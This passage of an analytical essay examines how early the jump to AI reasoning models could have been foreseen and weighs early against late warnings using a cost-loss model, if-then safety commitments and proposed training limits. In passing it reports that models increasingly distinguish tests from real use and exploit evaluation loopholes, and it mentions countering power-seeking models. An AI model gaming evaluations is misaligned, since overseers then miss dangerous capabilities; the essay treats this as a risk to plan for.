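The product forecasts became accurate only in the last few weeks before release. In late August, The Information reported that researchers hoped to launch Strawberry as soon as that autumn. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly preparing to launch new 'Strawberry' AI model* (2024) repeated an earlier claim that it scored above 90% on MATH. On 10 September, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned* (2024) relayed a report that the model would be released within two weeks and would usually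 think for 10 to 20 seconds. The release came two days later, and Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, identified the model as Strawberry. The MATH claim was right for o1, which scored 94.8%, but not for o1-preview, which scored 85.5%.

| Public date | Signal | Lead over o1-preview | Evidence about the method | Evidence about the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Jones | 41 months | Search can replace training in a board game | None for language models |
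| March 2022 | *STaR* | About 30 months | Models can learn from their own successful reasoning | Gain like a model 30 times larger, with no date |
| May 2023 | *Let's Verify Step by Step* | 15 months | Grading each step helps select good answers | 78% on a sample of MATH |
| July 2023 | Villalobos | 13 months | More inference compute can replace training compute | Possible size of a jump, with no date |
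| November 2023 | Reuters on Q\* | Just under 10 months | OpenAI is using a lot of computing power to solve mathematics problems | Grade-school level only |
| July 2024 | Reuters on Strawberry | 2 months | New training after pretraining, similar to STaR | None |
| August 2024 | Snell and colleagues | About 1 month | Revision and guided search improve answers | Gain like a model 14 times larger, except on the hardest problems |
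| 27 August 2024 | The Information on the launch | 16 days | Solves unfamiliar mathematics problems | None beyond a launch date |

The papers gave the longest lead times but would have been poor alarms. The four research signals from 2021 to July 2023 all count as false alarms if the event must follow within a year, and as correct if it may take up to four. Even with the four-year limit, the false-alarm rate would probably be very high, because so many other papers report promising techniques. The November 2023 report on Q\* is the earliest signal in the table to meet the one-year limit, and it also identified the developer.

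A few people had better evidence than rumours. Two of Reuters' sources said they had seen Q\* answer difficult science and mathematics questions in demonstrations early in 2024, and OpenAI showed the technology to American national security officials that summer. This gave the officials at most a few months of usable lead time, but they had seen the system work.

### What compute, benchmarks and evaluations showed

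An analyst tracking compute in 2024 had no sign that o1 was coming. By April, Epoch AI had a public dataset of 81 models trained with large amounts of compute. But o1 is about level with GPT-4o in the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026, so there was probably no bigger pretraining run to detect. Epoch AI had also estimated that every 5 to 14 months, better algorithms improved language models as much as doubling compute would. That estimate was an average over a decade of progress, so it couldn't show when one unusually productive idea would arrive.

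Compute trends pointed to Orion, OpenAI's next large language model, rather than Strawberry. Press reports in August 2024 described Strawberry's main purpose as producing training data for Orion, so a reader could reasonably have expected Orion to be the bigger advance. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, five points below the o1 model released two months earlier.

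The capability trends that people now consult didn't exist before reasoning models arrived in 2024. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, and Epoch AI launched its index later still. The index's scores, though calculated later, can be used to work out what a trend line would have implied. The highest score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. At that pace, reaching o1's score would have taken another four years, but it took six months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis used a longer history of scores, which rose about 8 points a year before the trend steepened. At that pace, reaching o1's score would have taken a year and a half.

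Evaluations of the models then available understated how much the next models would improve, even when testers used more compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 51% with one attempt per question and 56% when its most common answer out of 64 was used. o1-preview scored 73% with a single attempt. Testers who tried to predict its score by running GPT-4o 64 times would have concluded that extra inference compute added only about five points. Most of the gain required a model trained to use that compute well.

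METR tested o1-preview before its release but could not confidently set an upper limit on its capabilities in the time it had. Outsiders learned of this on the day of the release, so the test gave them no lead time.

### Signals that pointed elsewhere

In early 2024, several other lines of research looked as promising as reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, the approach that later succeeded. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes two extensions of STaR. V-STaR also used the model's wrong solutions, to train a second model that judged answers. Quiet-STaR taught a model to generate a short internal thought alongside every token it predicted. Other researchers were asking models to criticise and revise their own work, or searching through trees of possible steps.

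Step-by-step grading may have been the most misleading indicator, because OpenAI's paper favoured it so strongly. Snell and colleagues found that the step-level grades OpenAI had released were largely useless for training a grader for their own models, because even simple ways of choosing the best-rated answer exploited the grader's mistakes. When OpenAI announced o1, it credited reinforcement learning and didn't mention a step-level grader or a tree search. But it left out most of the details, so nobody can fully check Lambert's guess.

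The most misleading signal about speed came in November 2024, between the release and the acceleration, when several news organisations reported that OpenAI and its competitors were getting smaller improvements than they had hoped from bigger pretraining runs. The reports may have been right about the return on extra compute, which a capability index can't measure. But models without the new reasoning training stayed on or above their old trend, and GPT-4.5 scored two points above it. Anyone who took the reports to mean that AI as a whole was slowing down was badly wrong. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 136.6 in mid-November to 147.1 with o3 in April 2025, a gain that would have taken more than a year and a half at the older pace.

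Some analysts accepted that reasoning models were a big advance but expected it to happen only once. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, they argued that more than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models more time to think, and that there weren't enough chips to keep multiplying that time. The argument was plausible, but the reasoning models' line on the index kept rising by about 14 points a year until at least June 2026.

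### Who could have foreseen the speed

By late November 2023, an attentive outsider could have foreseen the method in outline. Published papers described its main ingredients, and the reports on Q\* linked them to a developer with the money to use them. The method's effect on the pace of progress was much harder to foresee. A new method can raise scores once without changing the growth rate, or it can change the growth rate as well, and a press report that a model can do grade-school mathematics is consistent with both.

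Before the release, Villalobos came closest to warning of both the jump and the faster improvement that followed. The estimate included a plausible mechanism and a rough size for the jump, and Villalobos singled out tasks whose answers are easy to check, which is where Epoch AI later found the acceleration. But Villalobos treated the gain as a one-time trade between two kinds of compute, gave no reason to expect reasoning models to keep improving two to three times as fast as others, and did not say when the jump would come.

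OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview was the first strong public evidence about the speed of progress. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose with more training on reasoning and more time spent thinking, and that the constraints on scaling these two new inputs were very different from those on pretraining. The announcement came 14 weeks before the acceleration, by the dating rule used here. The method's release was therefore a better indicator of faster progress than any trend or compute figure from the months before it.

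Two reasoning models were enough to detect a change, but estimating the new trend's rate took several more. On later index scores, the record for reasoning models rose by 6 points between o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview, and the full o1. Extending that growth rate to o3's release in April 2025 gives a score of about 150, while adding the older trend's growth to o1's score gives about 145. o3 scored 147.1, roughly halfway between the two estimates.

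## What an early or a late warning is worth

Readers of the November 2023 reports on Q\* had almost ten months' notice that OpenAI was working on a new method, but little idea how much it would matter. The September 2024 report on Strawberry gave readers far more information, but only two days before the release. Which warning was more valuable depends on what readers could have done with it and what they would have had to give up to do it.

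### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that an event has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that acting beforehand costs *C* and averts a share *s* of the loss. Someone who does nothing expects to lose *pL*. Someone who acts pays *C* whatever happens and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C}{sL}.$$

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and use it to work out who should act on a forecast. In their simplest version, acting averts the whole loss. With AI, the share *s* that acting averts depends on lead time, because people with less notice can save less.

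As an example, an event has a 20% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, in any unit. Responding takes 10 of the same units. An early signal goes off before 80% of events, has a false-alarm rate of 40%, and leaves time for a response that prevents 80% of the loss. A late signal goes off before 95% of events and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but by then a response prevents 20% of the loss.

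By Bayes' rule, the early alarm raises the probability of the event from 20% to 33%, and acting early is worthwhile when that probability exceeds 10/80, or 12.5%. The late alarm raises the probability to 83%, and acting late is worthwhile when it exceeds 10/20, or 50%. With either signal, it therefore makes sense to act if the alarm sounds and do nothing if it doesn't. The table gives the expected total for each policy.

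| Policy | Cost of acting | Loss despite acting | Loss when nobody acted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 20 | **20** |
| Always act early | 10 | 4 | 0 | **14** |
| Act on the early alarm | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4 | **12.0** |
| Act on the late alarm | 2.3 | 15.2 | 1 | **18.5** |

The early alarm is much more useful than the late one, although it is much less accurate. Two-thirds of early alarms are false, but acting on them cuts the expected total by 8, compared with 1.5 for late alarms.

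### What would change the ranking

Because the numbers are invented, the ranking matters less than the point at which it reverses. The late signal is worth more than the early one if the short-notice response averts more than about 54% of the loss. For a real danger, this threshold is often the most useful thing to estimate.

A late response may be good enough for fraud. Karnofsky suggests that if AI became very useful to fraudsters, early incidents would push banks to spend more on detection before the damage grew too large. By contrast, a month's notice would avert very little if a capable state were about to steal a model's weights, the files that make up a trained model. In a review of its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a report on protecting weights that describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

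Waiting has value because it brings better information. In the example, if the late response still averted 80% of the loss, acting on the late alarm would reduce the total from 12.0 to 7.1, so the better information is worth 4.9. But the response becomes less effective during the wait, which adds 11.4 to the total.

The early signal loses most of its advantage if it doesn't show what to prepare for. Suppose the signal could indicate either of two equally likely dangers, and the budget covers a defence against only one. The response averts 40% of the loss on average, and the total rises from 12.0 to 18.4, almost the same as for the late signal. In this example, knowing which danger is coming is worth about as much as having the extra time.

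A signal is also worthless if it can't change anyone's decision. With these costs, the early signal helps only if the event's starting probability is between about 7% and 30%. Below that range, acting isn't justified even if the signal goes off, and above it, people should act early whether or not it does.

The size of the loss has a similar effect. Once it exceeds about 163, always acting early is better than waiting for the early alarm, because the alarm misses one event in five. For a loss of 1,000, the total is 50 for always acting early and about 77 for waiting. Someone who gives a catastrophe on that scale a 20% chance therefore has no reason to wait for an indicator, but at a 1% chance it is better to wait for the early alarm and then act, even though the alarm raises the probability only to 2%. Much of the disagreement over how soon to act on AI arises because people who agree about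 an indicator start from very different probabilities.

### Preparing first and acting later

An early alarm doesn't have to set off the full response. Suppose it sets off only preparations, which cost 2 and allow the late response to avert 70% of the loss. People then act in full on the late alarm, prepared or not. If the two signals err independently, the expected total is

$$0.48(2)+0.23(10)+0.152(30)+0.038(80)+0.01(100)\approx 11.9.$$

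The first two terms are the cost of preparing and the cost of acting. The other three are the losses when both alarms go off, when only the late one does, and when the late one fails.

This is barely better than 12.0. Acting in full on the early alarm would cost less if preparation cost more than about 2.3 or raised the averted share to less than 69%. The assumption that the two signals miss independently matters less, because the total stays between 11.5 and 12.0 however much their misses overlap.

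The staged plan depends much more on the late signal's hit rate. If that fell from 95% to 70%, the total would rise to 14.4, and acting on the early alarm would be better. The hit rate could fall like this if the signal comes from tests of AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

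The main advantage of staging is fewer needless full responses. Acting on the early alarm means responding in full 48% of the time, and no event follows two-thirds of those responses. With staging, people respond in full 23% of the time, and about one in six of those responses is needless. If lost trust added 5 to the loss from each needless response, the totals would be 13.6 without staging and 12.1 with it.

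*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the American research organisation RAND, recommends that governments take some measures without waiting for a warning. They should build technical expertise, the capacity to test models, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination, because these would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Later measures should depend on the kind of evidence available. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, while help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible.

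That help has to be prepared in advance, though. RAND points out that retraining programmes, portable benefits and money for extra unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A government could set them up after an early warning and start paying out after a late one.

AI developers can similarly start work on protections before they have a model that needs them. Karnofsky lists three that could take a lot of work in advance: making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests, securing its weights against determined thieves, and having a strong plan to prevent, detect or counter a model that seeks power against people's wishes.

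The US government has already used one late-stage measure. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking skills.

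| Stage | Suitable measures | What a false alarm wastes |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | Hire experts, build testing capacity, track trends | Nothing, because no alarm is needed |
| After an early, vague alarm | Build and test safeguards, improve security, set up retraining programmes | The cost of preparing, less whatever stays useful |
| After a late, specific alarm | Switch on safeguards, restrict access, delay a release | Lost sales and delayed benefits |

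A developer can also create lead time by slowing down. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use significantly more capable models to help improve future ones.

If a delay in the worked example adds 5 to the cost of acting on the late alarm but raises the share averted from 20% to 50%, the late signal's total falls from 18.5 to about 14. A delay of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for the six-week programme of software repairs considered earlier, but far too short for a new law. The delay helps only if people use the time and other developers don't release an equally dangerous model meanwhile.

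### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers seldom know any of these numbers. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say how to resolve the dilemma.

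The case for acting early is that some harms can't be undone and some institutions can't move fast. The loss from a faulty product is limited if the company can withdraw it and compensate customers, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. When institutions are slow, a late response prevents less of the loss. A law that takes two years to pass prevents nothing if the warning comes six months before the event. Anthropic observes that governments have been slow to act on AI safety despite three years of rapid AI progress.

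RAND adds that preparing too early for transformative AI wastes little if the preparations keep their value. If transformative AI came in 2050, a government that had begun preparing in the 2020s would still have gained skilled staff and better tests. For security measures, RAND advises planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

RAND also gives reasons not to put too much weight on short timelines. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and hinder defensive uses of AI. They can also deter research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. These harms are spread out and delayed, so they are easy to underestimate compared with a vivid catastrophe. RAND warns that, taken to extremes, the argument that acting too late is worse than acting too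 early can justify almost any precaution.

In the example, the early alarm is worth acting on until the cost of acting reaches about 27. The visible cost is 10, so hidden costs would have to reach about 17 to reverse the decision. That could easily happen if a measure outlasts its purpose. A rule that costs 10 a year, for example, exceeds the limit if it stays in force for three years. Slow institutions are therefore a reason both to act early and to wait, since a government that takes years to pass a rule may take just as long to repeal it. An expiry date would limit the cost of a slow repeal.

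Waiting can also improve the response. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, it left safeguards for models several generations away largely undefined because it found them hard to specify. If it had committed to detailed measures then, some would probably have been wrong for the models that arrived.

RAND recommends looking for actions that do reasonably well across many possible futures. This is good advice for decisions about investing in testing capacity and expert staff. But some expensive measures, such as a long pause in development, are worthwhile only if a particular danger is close. To decide on those, people still have to estimate the probability that the danger is close and the share of the loss that a later response would avert.

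### Do false alarms cost credibility?

Opponents of early warnings often fear that people will stop listening after a few false ones, but the evidence from natural disasters is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), which surveyed coastal households about their decisions in two hurricanes within two months of each other, found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated.

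The two findings may not conflict. Coastal residents have days to follow a hurricane's path and can see why it missed them, while people under a tornado warning have minutes and often see nothing. If that explains the difference, people forgive a false alarm more readily when they understand why it happened. The tornado study also compares places that may differ in other ways.

In the worked example, distrust would make the early signal worse than the late one only if it led people to ignore a random share of early alarms greater than 81%. The greater danger is that distrust spreads from early alarms to late ones. If it made people ignore half of the late alarms, the total for the staged plan would rise from 11.9 to 16.4.

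Evidence from AI is thin. The biology warnings of 2025 are the closest test, because the later trial with novices didn't clearly support them. Anthropic reports that it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because it was unsure whether models had passed its thresholds. But this doesn't show that people had trusted earlier warnings and then stopped. RAND also notes that no single AI milestone has led to dramatic policy change, so people may never have had a habit of responding to lose.

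Whoever issues an early warning can limit the damage from false alarms by stating the probability. If a warning means a one-in-three chance, the danger should fail to appear two times out of three, but an audience told only that it is coming will see each of those times as a mistake. It also helps to ask only for cheap preparation at this stage, since few people resent a safeguard that a company built and didn't need.

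### If-then commitments and automatic tripwires

Agreeing on a response in advance shortens the decision delay, because people don't have to argue about it after the alarm. This is one attraction of if-then commitments, which tie a developer's protections to its models' capabilities. Karnofsky argues that they let companies plan ahead for difficult protections without slowing development unnecessarily. In principle, the protections should satisfy the cost-loss rule, so that the reduction in expected damage (*psL*) exceeds their cost (*C*), including the benefits people lose while a model is delayed or restricted.

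Karnofsky concedes that nobody has done this calculation thoroughly for any tripwire. But he thinks AI companies shouldn't wait for a full cost-benefit analysis before planning protections, since they don't wait for one before building bigger systems.

Anthropic was the first to publish a detailed policy of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

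Anthropic's review in February 2026 found that the approach had partly worked. The prospect of reaching a threshold led the company to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and it switched on the stronger protections in May 2025 at reasonable cost. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. The quick biology tests could no longer show whether its models were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time slower studies finished.

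The protections for higher levels were a bigger problem, since some might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic therefore replaced its commitments with a list of what it will do regardless of its competitors, and a separate list of what the whole industry should do. It also sets public goals, which it calls non-binding, and publishes a report on risk every three to six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they could double more than one and a half times between reports.

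The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable, though it still describes changing the policy openly as better than breaking a promise later. The objection is fair because discretion lets a company respond sensibly to an ambiguous result but also makes a clear one easier to explain away. However, if a rigid commitment would force a company to stop work when a model passes a threshold, its staff have a strong motive to conclude that the model hasn't passed.

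RAND advises governments not to use indicators as tripwires for automatic strategic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, without much effect on policy. RAND thinks indicators are more useful for organising regular assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary.

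RAND's approach has something in common with if-then commitments, because it also calls for explicit triggers for reassessment. It suggests two: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any assumption that powerful AI is far off, but they wouldn't be committed to a particular response.

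Even these triggers are open to dispute. The long software projects that Cotra described in March 2026 all had very precise specifications, so planners could reasonably disagree about whether the first trigger had gone off. A mistake would matter little if the trigger led only to a review, which takes a few meetings, but a mistake in either direction could do serious harm if the trigger led to a halt in development.

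The worked example suggests automating the steps that bring only a small loss if they prove unnecessary, and leaving more room for judgment over the others. Preparing unnecessarily brings a loss of 2, which is small enough to accept in exchange for speed. An unnecessary full response brings a loss of 10, and people have a more specific signal to examine by the time they consider one. But judgment takes time, and a late alarm leaves little of it. A company or government could therefore agree on a default, such as restricting access to the model until the decision is made.

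Pachocki's proposal for common limits is the newest version of an if-then commitment, and it responds unusually to a vague warning. In the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. The condition for going beyond a limit could be, for example, having a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning.

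Better monitoring would help against many different dangers, so it suits an alarm that doesn't identify a specific one. The weak point is the use of loss as the measure. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Loss also misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warned, so the agreed response might never begin.
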